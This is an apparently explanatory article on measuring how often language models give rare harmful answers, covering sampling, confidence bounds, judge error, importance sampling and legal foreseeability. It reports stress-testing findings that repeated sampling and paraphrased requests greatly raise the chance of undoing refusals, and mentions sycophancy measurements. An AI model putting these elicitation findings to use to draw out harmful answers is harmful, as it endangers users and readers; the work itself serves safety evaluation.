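# Estimating Whether Rare Harmful Outputs of Language Models Were Foreseeable

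## What makes a harmful output rare, and what would it mean to foresee it?

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time, and most chatbots choose each piece partly at random. A chatbot can therefore refuse a dangerous request thousands of times and then comply with it once. If somebody gets hurt after that one answer, a court may have to decide whether the developer could have foreseen it. Researchers can estimate how often a model produces harmful text, including text that nobody has yet seen it produce. Courts test foreseeability by considering whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated a risk of harm. Applying the estimates to this test requires knowing which probability an estimate measures and what exactly the developer is supposed to have foreseen.

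### How a model picks its words

The pieces are tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks. A model has a fixed vocabulary of them, usually tens or hundreds of thousands. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If token i has the score z_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

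T is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can choose. Software called the decoder draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text. The calculation then repeats for the next token.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case. A customer-service agent has four possible next tokens, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The scores stay the same throughout and only the temperature changes:

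| Next token | Chance at temperature 0.5 | Chance at temperature 1.0 | Chance at temperature 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

The least likely token's probability rises from about one in a thousand to about eight in a hundred without any change to the model. The probability of harm therefore depends on the settings as well as the model. Some decoders also exclude the least likely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total. All other tokens have a probability of exactly zero for that step.

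*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the text before it. Almost any long answer is therefore very unlikely to appear word for word, even a harmless one such as a cake recipe. Safety depends on the combined probability of all the answers that count as harmful, rather than the probability of any single one.

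### Why one prompt can yield a refusal and a harmful answer

Whether a model refuses a harmful request seems to depend heavily on how its answer begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compares Llama and Gemma models before and after safety training, and reports that the training changed the probabilities of the first few tokens far more than those of later ones. Refusals tend to open with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the rest follows from those words. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that inserting "I can't" at the start of its answers made an agent running on Llama-3.1-8B refuse every harmful task in one of the test sets. So if the opening token of a refusal has a probability slightly below one, the remaining probability goes to answers that start some other way.

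The turning point can also come later in an answer. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) went through GPT-3.5's answers token by token, swapped in plausible alternatives and let the model continue from each. They found "forking tokens", where a single substitution led to a different conclusion, and some of these were punctuation marks. They used ordinary evaluation tasks rather than dangerous requests, so the study supports the mechanism but doesn't show how often it undoes a refusal.

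In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests at temperature 1.0. None of the requests used a jailbreak (wording crafted to defeat safety training). A second model judged which answers were harmful. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 samples, 74.0% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

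A model's output can vary even at temperature zero, where the decoder always takes the top token. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He asked a large Qwen model to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the result, and that order depended on how many requests the server was handling together. Other people's traffic could therefore change which of two nearly tied tokens came out on top. After He replaced the routines responsible, all 1,000 texts were identical.

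The effect of temperature on safety varies between studies. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four small models on 876 harmful prompts, using 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts changed label (refusal, partial answer or compliance) at least once. With the temperature held fixed, 5% to 12% of prompts changed label at zero, partly because the judge changed its verdict, and roughly 13% to 24% did at 1.0. But full compliance was lowest at 1.0, possibly because answers at higher temperatures were too incoherent to be useful. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, found the opposite trend in one small Gemma model, where failures rose from about 5.5% at temperature zero to 7.6% at 1.0. Broadwater counted non-refusals as well as explicitly harmful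 text as failures, and used different prompts, so the two results need not conflict. In both studies, some failures remained at temperature zero.

### An unusual prompt or an unlucky sample

A harmful output can be rare because very few people type the prompt that produces it, or because the model very rarely produces it in response to a common prompt.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study rarity that comes from the prompt alone. They run small models at temperature zero, so that each input has one fixed output, draw inputs at random from a stated distribution, and ask how often a chosen token comes out. Their targets appear between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs, and they had to run about 4.3 billion inputs through each model for each distribution to find the true frequencies. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models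 with Proper Evaluation* (2026) keeps the same set-up. Angell and colleagues instead fix the prompt and let only the answer vary. In real traffic both the prompt and the answer vary, and each source of variation needs its own measure.

Write h(x, y) = 1 when the judge counts answer y to prompt x as harmful, and 0 otherwise. The *per-prompt harm probability* is the chance that one sampled answer to a fixed prompt is harmful:

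p(x) = Pr[ h(x, y) = 1 ], with y sampled from the model's answers to x

Angell and colleagues call this "query risk", and Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call it "elicitation probability". The *population harm rate* averages it over the prompts that people send:

R = Σ_x D(x) · p(x)

Here D is the input distribution, the population of prompts with their frequencies, and D(x) is the share of prompts that are exactly x. A population harm rate is meaningful only for a stated D, because the same model has different rates among schoolchildren doing homework and among people trying to break it.

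Very different models can have the same population harm rate, R. Suppose one chatbot has a harm probability of one in 10 million on every prompt, while another is safe except on one prompt in 10 million, which it always answers harmfully. R is one in 10 million for both. For the first chatbot, no prompt is riskier than another, and anyone who asks often enough will eventually get a harmful answer. Anyone who finds the second chatbot's bad prompt can reproduce the harm at will, but a developer who finds it first can block it.

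Actual models fall in between, and rewording a question in a way that a person would consider equivalent can greatly change the risk of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 of their requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the model being tested. For Microsoft's Phi-4, a question about how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender had an estimated harm probability of 5 in a trillion. The worst of its 25 rewordings, which asked for "ways to belittle someone", had an estimated probability of 1.5 in a thousand, about 300 million times higher. The exact ratio is unreliable because the smaller estimate is far too low to confirm by direct sampling. But a rate of 1.5 in a thousand is easy to check by repeated sampling, and when the researchers sampled from the paraphrases with the highest estimates, harmful answers did turn up sooner.

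### From one conversation to a billion

If one trial has a harm probability p, it passes safely with probability 1 − p. When n trials are independent, all of them pass safely with probability (1 − p)^n, because the probabilities multiply. The chance of at least one harmful output is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)^n

For small p, the chance of at least one harmful output in n queries is very nearly 1 − e^(−np), while the expected number of harmful outputs is np. The two are easy to confuse, and Angell and colleagues do so in a footnote about a million queries that each carry a one-in-a-million risk. The expected count is one, but the chance of seeing at least one harmful output is about 63%, because the expected count averages over runs with none and runs with several.

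When the prompts differ, each has its own probability, and Jones and colleagues use the more general form 1 − ∏(1 − p_i). If every conversation is a fresh draw of both a prompt and an answer, R can replace p. These formulas assume that the draws are independent, which is reasonable for the random draws inside the model but less so for people, who copy each other. A phrasing that works may spread online and arrive thousands of times in a week. Such clustering doesn't change the expected count as long as the average rate stays the same, but the formula for the probability of at least one harmful output no longer holds.

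The example from here on is a chatbot with 1 billion conversations a year and a population harm rate of one in 10 million. For simplicity, each conversation counts as one prompt and one answer.

| Conversations | Expected harmful outputs | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 300 (one regular user, one year) | 0.00003 | 0.003% |
| 10,000 (a test before release) | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 2.7 million (one day) | 0.27 | 24% |
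| 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 billion (one year) | 100 | practically 100% |

So the developer should expect about 100 harmful outputs a year, or one every three or four days. If the conversations are independent, the yearly total would fall between 80 and 120 about 95% of the time. The test before release would almost certainly have found none. Confidence bounds show how much such a result rules out. How many of the harmful outputs hurt anybody depends on who reads them and what those people do next.

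The same arithmetic applies to the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, then with 10,000 samples per prompt, about 63% of prompts would have at least one answer falsely labelled harmful. In the example, the measured harm rate would be roughly a thousand times too high.

### Three things a developer might foresee

A court judges foreseeability after an injury, by asking what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated before it. A classic statement comes from the Privy Council's *Overseas Tankship v. Morts Dock & Engineering Co., Ltd* (1961), known as *The Wagon Mound*. Viscount Simonds said there that "even a fool is wise" after the event, and that only the foresight of the reasonable man can determine responsibility, as quoted in a 1963 English Court of Appeal judgment available on BAILII. The fact that the chatbot gave the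 answer is therefore no evidence that anyone should have expected it.

Foreseeing a harmful output has to mean more than knowing it is possible. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so unless the decoder cuts off the tail, every model can in principle produce every text, and by that standard every developer would foresee everything. Broadwater makes the related practical point that a failure can nearly always occur, so the question for deployment is how often it does.

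A developer can foresee *that some such output will occur* from the scale of use and a rough estimate of the rate. If the developer in the example knew only that the rate was between one in a million and one in 100 million, the expected yearly count would be between 10 and 1,000, and at least one harmful output would be almost certain even at the low end. By contrast, if a billion people asked Phi-4's question about gender in its original wording, the estimate for that wording, taken at face value, gives an expected 0.005 harmful answers, so a developer would have no reason to expect one, although it is possible.

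Foreseeing *the frequency* is harder. To predict 100 harmful outputs a year rather than 10 or 1,000, the developer needs a decent estimate of the population harm rate, which requires knowing or guessing what people will type. The paraphrase results suggest that this estimate can be badly wrong when the test prompts are worded differently from the real ones.

A developer usually cannot foresee that a model will give a particular harmful output to a particular person. Even a developer who knew the example's harm rate exactly could say only that a randomly chosen conversation had a one in 10 million chance of harm. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the sampling is not truly random, because the model, the context, the numerical environment and the state of the random-number generator together determine the output. But nobody knows all of these before the user has typed anything. The exception is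 a prompt with a harm probability near one. A developer who has found such a prompt knows that the next person to type it will almost certainly get a harmful output, but not who that person will be.

Legal scholars have encountered the same distinction. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that language models strain the law of proximate cause, which ties liability to foreseeable harm, because a developer cannot predict which falsehood a model will produce from a new input. The paper also reports other scholars' reply that failures are foreseeable as a class even when a single instance is not. It accepts that foreseeing the class helps to show that a developer owed some duty of care, but this leaves open how to divide the fault when developer and user both contributed to the outcome. In the example, the class is the 100 outputs a year and the instance is one of them reaching one reader. The test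 in *The Wagon Mound* was whether the damage was "of such a kind" as a reasonable man should have foreseen. That test concerns a class, so the result depends a good deal on how broadly a court describes the kind of damage.

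## What does a clean test run rule out?

The example chatbot gives one harmful answer in 10 million, so a test of 10,000 conversations would produce no failures 99.9% of the time. Its developer sees only the clean result and has to work out which harm rates could plausibly have produced it.

### From zero failures to an upper bound

If the true rate is p, n independent trials all pass with probability (1 − p)^n, so a high rate makes a clean run unlikely. The usual convention is to reject every rate at which a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the 95% upper bound:

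(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalizing it in 1983.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the harm rate | Harmful outputs in 1 billion conversations at that rate |
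|---|---|---|
| 520 | 1 in 174 | 5.7 million |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 3,300 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | about 1 in 330,000 | 3,000 |
| 30 million | about 1 in 10 million | 100 |

The first row is the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. The second is the size of the example's test before release. A clean run of that test cannot rule out 300,000 harmful outputs a year, so it gives the developer no good reason to expect a year without harm.

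Showing that the rate is below one in 10 million takes about 30 million clean samples, and the chatbot is likely to produce them only if its rate is considerably lower than that. At a rate of exactly one in 10 million, a run of 30 million samples would be clean only 5% of the time, compared with about 74% at one in 100 million. Measuring a rate takes more samples than putting an upper bound on it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes about 10 million samples. By the rule of three, 300,000 clean samples would be enough to put an upper bound at one in 100,000.

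The 95% means that if many developers calculated such bounds, at least 95% of the bounds would lie above the true rates. The chance that one particular chatbot's rate lies below its bound also depends on what the developer had reason to believe before the test. Kaur therefore compares how probable a clean run is under two rival rates. With 520 prompts, a clean run is 0.77 times as probable at a rate of one in 1,000 as at one in 2,000. A developer who had thought the two rates equally likely should still give the higher one a chance of about 44%. In the example, 10,000 clean conversations would barely help to decide between one in 10 million and one in 100 million, lowering the chance of the higher rate from 50% to 49.98%.

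Clean runs are much more useful for ruling out common harms than rare ones. At a harm rate of 1%, a test of 299 prompts would come out clean less than 5% of the time. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

### When the test finds a few failures

The Clopper–Pearson interval extends this reasoning to any number of failures. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply it to the harm probability of a single prompt. With k failures in n trials, the two ends of the interval solve

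Pr[ k or fewer failures, if the rate is p_upper ] = α/2

Pr[ k or more failures, if the rate is p_lower ] = α/2

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05. The probabilities come from the binomial distribution, in which the probability of exactly i failures in n trials is C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n − i), where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of n. When k is zero, the interval runs from zero to 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n. This upper end is higher than the rule of three's 3/n because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% for each tail, while the rule of three puts the full 5% in one tail. Two reports on the same clean run can therefore give different bounds and both be right.

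| Harmful outputs in 10,000 samples | 95% interval for the rate, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.025 to 5.6 |
| 4 | 1.1 to 10.2 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |

A single harmful output raises the lower end of the interval for the rate above zero, which no clean run can do, but the upper end is still about 220 times the lower. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model's answers to one prompt at two temperatures. They saw no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0, where the ends of the interval jumped each time another harmful answer appeared.

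### Ten thousand answers to the same request

The repeated-sampling experiment by Angell and colleagues shows how much a test with one answer per prompt can miss. For each of the five open models, the table gives the share of the 313 requests that drew a harmful answer when the model gave a single greedy answer (always choosing the most probable token), and the share that drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples.

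| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 samples | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% | 82.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% | 72.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% | 62.3 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% | 26.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% | 17.6 |

The number of samples also changed which model looked safer. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per request it had given harmful answers to more. A developer choosing between the two on a quick test could therefore pick the one that fails on more requests in heavy use.

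By the formula above, one clean answer sampled at temperature 1.0 allows any harm probability up to 95%. A greedy answer is not a random draw, so it gives no such bound. With 10,000 samples per request, Olmo-3-7B gave no harmful answer to 82.1% of the requests, but the upper bound for each of those is still about 3 in 10,000. Lowering it to one in 10 million for all 313 requests would take 9.4 billion clean answers, which is why Angell and colleagues turned to importance sampling. Every request in the set asks for something harmful, so their percentages are not population harm rates.

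### A judge that makes mistakes

All these calculations assume that the judge is always right. Let r be the share of harmful outputs that the judge catches and f the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. If the true rate is R, the measured rate is

m = r · R + f · (1 − R)

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues use this formula at Pinterest, where a language model labels posts (*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, 2026). They point out that when one item in 1,000 breaks the rules, a false-positive rate of one in 1,000 makes about half of all flags wrong.

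When harms are rarer, false flags far outnumber correct ones. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared its automated judge with human labels on 600 jailbreak attempts. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless responses and missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks. If a judge with these error rates screened the example's billion conversations, it would catch about 76 of the 100 harmful outputs and wrongly flag 23 million other conversations. Only about one flag in 300,000 would be correct. Everyday conversations are probably easier to judge than jailbreak attempts, but even one false flag per million conversations would produce 1,000 false flags and at most 100 correct ones.

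If the judge's error rates are known, the formula can be turned round to recover the true rate:

R = (m − f) / (r − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends, with r and f estimated from a set of outputs whose correct labels are known. For very rare harms, f would have to be estimated more precisely than is practical. If f is one in 10,000 and R is one in 10 million, estimating f to within one in 10 million would take about 10 billion harmless outputs with human labels. A bad enough judge also cancels the benefit of a large sample. In experiments for *Noisy but Valid* (2026), a judge that caught 95% of failures but also flagged half of the acceptable answers was no more useful than a much smaller set of human labels.

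Having people reread only the outputs that the judge flags takes far less work. In a run of 30 million samples, a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 would give them about 3,000 false flags to read. But they wouldn't see the harmful outputs that the judge missed. If the judge catches only a share r of harmful outputs, the bound from a clean run rises from 3/n to about 3/(r · n). After 10,000 clean samples, the bound is 3.9 in 10,000 for a judge that misses 23.6% of harmful outputs, and 15 in 10,000 for one that misses 80%.

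A clean test run puts no upper bound on the rate of harmful outputs if the judge might catch none of them. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automated quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks, and did not use the scores that a language model gave the same conversations. No correction can recover the defect rate from zero flags by such a gate. The defects were errors such as wrong carts and mishandled confirmations, not dangerous text, but a safety filter could fail in the same way.

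A high agreement rate between judges is weak reassurance, because two judges who called every answer harmless would always agree. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) reports a case in which two judges agreed on 98.8% of answers. Their kappa, a score that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.387 because harmful answers were so rare.

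Judge error could also have inflated the results of Angell and colleagues, who counted an answer as harmful when a model called the StrongREJECT judge scored it at least 0.75 out of 1. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had people label 6,642 outputs that a StrongREJECT judge had scored above 0.5, and they found a substantial share harmless. Such errors especially inflated the measured success of an attack that made up to 10,000 attempts per request. The comparison with Angell and colleagues is inexact because *A Coin Flip for Safety* used attacks and a lower threshold. But if Angell and colleagues' judge had wrongly flagged just one in 50,000 of Olmo-3-7B's harmless answers, about 18% of requests would have received a false flag, enough to account for the model's whole 17.9%. The same error rate could not explain most of the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. Without human checks of the flagged answers,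 the larger increases are therefore better evidence than the smaller ones.

### Trials that are not independent

Prompts in a benchmark often resemble each other because their writers work from templates and paraphrases. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the next, so the second refusal adds less information than the first.

Survey statisticians adjust for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is now the average size of a family of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation within a family. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. In an example from Kaur, families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 have a design effect of 3.4. Ten thousand such prompts provide about as much information as 2,900 independent ones, so the upper bound rises from 3 in 10,000 to roughly 10 in 10,000. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends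 modelling the correlation directly when it is large.

The estimated rate also depends on what a report counts as a trial. Anthropic reported in its model card for Claude 2 that 4 of 328 test prompts had produced a response worse than a standard refusal. Kaur treats each prompt as a trial and calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't publish how many of them were harmful. Users receive responses, so the rate per response is the one that matters to them, and readers can't calculate it from the card.

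### The prompts that people actually send

Engineers who test conventional software have long called the input distribution the operational profile. It lists the kinds of demand users place on a program and how often each occurs. The frequencies matter because a fault causes a failure only when an input triggers it. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the known faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of these faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many.

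A zero-failure bound therefore holds only for the profile from which the testers drew their prompts. If 1% of the example chatbot's real conversations were of a kind missing from the test, and one in 1,000 of those ended in a harmful answer, these conversations alone would produce 10,000 harmful outputs a year. Further testing on the old prompts would not reveal them. Kim and colleagues found failures concentrated in this way when they varied the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems. In one problem, about 82% of the errors made by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when the problem used the fraction 2/7.

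Public safety benchmarks differ a good deal from ordinary use. Kaur compared two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The difference is partly deliberate because the benchmarks imitate attackers. Kaur had no large collection of real attacks to compare them with.

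*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines reliability as the probability that a model completes a stated number of future tasks without failure, when the tasks come from a stated operational profile. The method divides use into domains and subdomains, estimates a success rate for each, and weights each rate by how often users need that kind of task. It gives a range rather than a single figure, to reflect uncertainty about the assessor's prior beliefs.

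In their tests, GPT-4o answered 90.9% of questions correctly on one reading-comprehension set and 55.2% on another. If nine-tenths of users' questions resembled the first set, the overall success rate would be 87.3%. With the proportions reversed, it would be 58.8% for the same model. The researchers had no records of real use, so they weighted each set by its size. They also assumed that every task starts in a fresh session, which excludes long conversations and agents with memory. The errors in these tests are frequent and harmless, and we can't assume that the method would work as well for harms with a rate of one in 10 million. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) extends the approach to systems of several agents and estimates the usage profile from logs, allowing for the uncertainty from short logs.

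If wording matters as much as the paraphrase results suggest, even a correct list of topics is not enough. Zhao argues that assessors also need to know how often users phrase the same request in each way. In Zhao's example of a complete claim, the 95% upper bound on a customer-service model's serious failures per billing conversation must be below 2.5% for a stated population of customers and a stated version of the service. By the zero-failure formula, 119 clean conversations would be enough if they were independent, came from those customers and were judged accurately. A change to the model, its instructions, its decoder settings or its users could make the result out of date.

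## How can importance sampling measure a harm too rare to observe?

When a harm is rare, sampling directly from the model is inefficient because almost every answer is harmless. Importance sampling draws answers from an altered distribution in which the harm is common, then weights them to correct for the alteration. A thousand of these samples can estimate the harm's probability as precisely as a hundred million ordinary ones, provided that the altered distribution covers the harmful answers the model could give. This coverage is hard to check, and most doubts about the method concern it.

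### The estimator

With the prompt fixed, write P(y) for the probability that the model gives answer y, and h(y) for the judge's verdict of 1 or 0. The per-prompt harm probability is then

p = Σ_y P(y) · h(y)

Now pick a second distribution over answers, Q(y), the proposal distribution. Multiplying and dividing by Q(y) changes nothing:

p = Σ_y Q(y) · [P(y) / Q(y)] · h(y)

The right-hand side is the average value of [P(y) / Q(y)] · h(y) when the answers come from Q. So the tester draws n answers from Q and computes

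p̂ = (1/n) Σ_i w(y_i) · h(y_i), with w(y) = P(y) / Q(y)

The ratio w is the importance weight. If the proposal gives an answer 1,000 times as often as the model does, that answer counts as a thousandth of a hit. By the second equation, each term in the sum has an expected value of p, so the average of the terms does too. The estimator is therefore unbiased, which means its errors average out to zero over many repetitions, although a single estimate can still be far from p.

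The proof requires Q(y) > 0 wherever P(y) · h(y) > 0, which means the proposal must be able to give every harmful answer that the model can give. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) state this support condition in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, while Angell and colleagues use a stricter one, which requires that the proposal can give every answer the model can, harmful or harmless. If half of p comes from answers that the proposal never gives, the estimate converges to half the true value, and drawing more samples doesn't correct it. Top-k or top-p sampling in the proposal can violate the condition by excluding tokens.

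### Why the proposal decides the error

Suppose a model gives harmful answers with a probability of one in a million, and the proposal distribution produces them 10% of the time. If all the harmful answers have equal weights, each weight is 0.000001 / 0.1, or one in 100,000. A run of 1,000 samples from the proposal contains about 100 harmful answers, with a standard deviation of about 9.5, so the estimate has a relative error of about 10%. Naive sampling would need about 110 million answers to reach the same relative error.

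Naive sampling would need about 1.1 billion conversations, more than a year's traffic, to measure the example chatbot's rate of one in 10 million. An equally good proposal would still need only 1,000 samples.

The equal weights matter a great deal. Yang and colleagues split the squared relative error into two parts:

(1/n) · [ (1 − r)/r + χ²/r ]

Here r is the probability that the proposal produces a harmful answer, and χ² measures how unevenly the proposal boosts the harmful answers. When the weights are equal, χ² is zero and the formula gives the 10% above.

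Now suppose there are two kinds of harmful answer, each with half of the one-in-a-million probability. The proposal produces the first kind 9.99% of the time and the second only 0.01% of the time, so its total harm probability is still a tenth. But in about nine runs out of ten, the 1,000 samples include nothing of the second kind, and the estimate is about half the true value. The relative error calculated from those samples is still about 10%, so a tester who does only one run would usually get an estimate that is too low and see no sign of the problem. In most of the other runs, one answer of the second kind raises the estimate to about 5.5 times the true value. The estimate is correct on average across runs, but its true relative error, calculated from the formula, is about 158%.

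Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove a general version of this result in *The sample size required in importance sampling*. Estimating a rare event's probability takes about e^L samples, where L is the average of ln[ P(y) / (p · Q(y)) ] over the harmful answers that the model itself would give, provided the logarithm stays close to that average. With far fewer samples, the estimate will probably be too low. They also warn against using the sample variance to judge convergence, because the sample is missing the answers that would reveal the problem, as in the two-kinds case.

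Weights are likely to be uneven for language models because an answer's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If the proposal makes each token of a 200-token answer 10% less likely than the model does, the answer's weight is about 1.4 billion.

### A deliberately less safe copy

The best possible proposal is the model's own distribution with all the harmless answers removed, P(y) · h(y) / p. Every sample would then be harmful and have weight p, so one sample would be enough to find p. Building this proposal would require already knowing p, so testers look for one close to it.

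Angell and colleagues start from the model under test and shift its internal activity while it writes, so that it complies more often. Stronger shifts produce more harm, but they also make the answers less like the model's own, which makes the weights more uneven. One of their two ways to keep the proposal close to the original model is to average the altered model's probabilities with the original's at each token. If the original has a share α in the average, no token's probability falls below α times its original value, so the support condition holds. This guarantee is weak because, with α at 0.1, the ratio of a token's original probability to its proposal probability can be as high as 10, and ten such ratios can multiply to 10 billion.

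The other technique is to have the altered model write only the opening of the answer and the original model finish it. Refusal depends heavily on the opening tokens, so a short altered opening can be enough to avoid one. After the switch, the sampling distribution is identical to the original model's, so every later token contributes a ratio of exactly one.

That leaves three settings to choose: the strength of the shift, the share in the mix and the point of the switch. They choose them by the cross-entropy method:

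1. Draw answers from many candidate proposals with randomly chosen settings.
2. Keep the answers that the judge calls harmful, and weight each by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the random mixture of candidates.
3. For each candidate, add up the weighted logarithms of the probabilities it gives to those answers.
4. Take the candidate with the highest total.

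The method selects the candidate with the smallest estimated L, the quantity that sets the sample size in Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem. The second step is the weak point because it needs harmful answers, and Yang and colleagues object that obtaining those can itself be a rare-event problem.

Angell and colleagues tested importance sampling on 313 harmful requests that they had also sampled 10,000 times each. They used a tenth of the requests to choose a single proposal for each model, then applied it to all 313. The estimates generally agreed with those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities near one in 10,000. They ran the same comparison on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts), with 20 leading but innocent questions for each. The advantage over naive sampling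 again grew as the behaviour became rarer.

The agreement is good evidence that importance sampling is accurate for harms with a probability of one in 1,000, weak evidence near one in 10,000, and no evidence for anything much rarer. At one in 10,000, brute force with 10,000 answers finds one harmful answer on average, which barely narrows down the true rate. The comparison also leaves out every request for which brute force found no harmful answers.

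### What rewording does to the estimates

Cheap estimates made it possible to test thousands of paraphrases. The Phi-4 question about gender, whose estimate rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand, had plenty of company. These are the other results that Angell and colleagues list for two requests drawn at random:

| Subject of the request | Model | Original wording | Worst of 25 rewordings |
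|---|---|---|---|
| Making someone feel inferior because of their gender | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 in 10 million | 1.4 in 1,000 |
| Same | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 14% |
| Spreading xenophobic attitudes | Phi-4 | 9.3 in 10 million | 19% |
| Same | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 in 10 million | 28% |
| Same | Qwen2.5-7B | 2 in 10,000 | 45% |

The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, but naive sampling broadly confirms the large values. On a subset of 100 requests, naive sampling drew 100 answers per request. With the original wording, at least one answer was harmful for 11% of requests with Llama-3.1-8B, 5% with Phi-4 and 17% with Qwen2.5-7B. With the worst rewording, the shares were 61%, 31% and 64%.

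So an accurate estimate for one wording can be nearly useless for the subject as a whole. For example, if just one in 1,000 people making the xenophobia request to Phi-4 used the worst wording, the average probability of harm would be at least 1.9 in 10,000, about 200 times the figure for the original wording.

### How far to trust 5 in a trillion

Checking the Phi-4 estimate by direct sampling would take 200 billion answers to expect one harmful answer, and about 20 trillion to measure the rate to within 10%.

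The arithmetic gives some reason to doubt the estimate. Angell and colleagues used at most 1,000 samples per request, so for an average of 5 in a trillion, the weights of all the harmful answers can have totaled no more than 5 in a billion. Every harmful answer in the sample was therefore at least 200 million times more likely under the proposal than under Phi-4, which would almost never give such answers. Phi-4 may have no more likely way of answering harmfully, or it may have one that the proposal rarely produces. If Phi-4 gave some other kind of harmful answer once in 10 million times, and the proposal gave it once in 10,000, then 1,000 samples would miss it about 90% of the time, and the estimate would then be 20,000 times too low.

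The judge's mistakes are a second problem, as they are for naive sampling. If the judge wrongly flagged even one in a billion of Phi-4's harmless answers, the probability of a flagged answer would be about 200 times the estimate of 5 in a trillion. The estimate would then be that low only because the sample happened to contain no such mistake.

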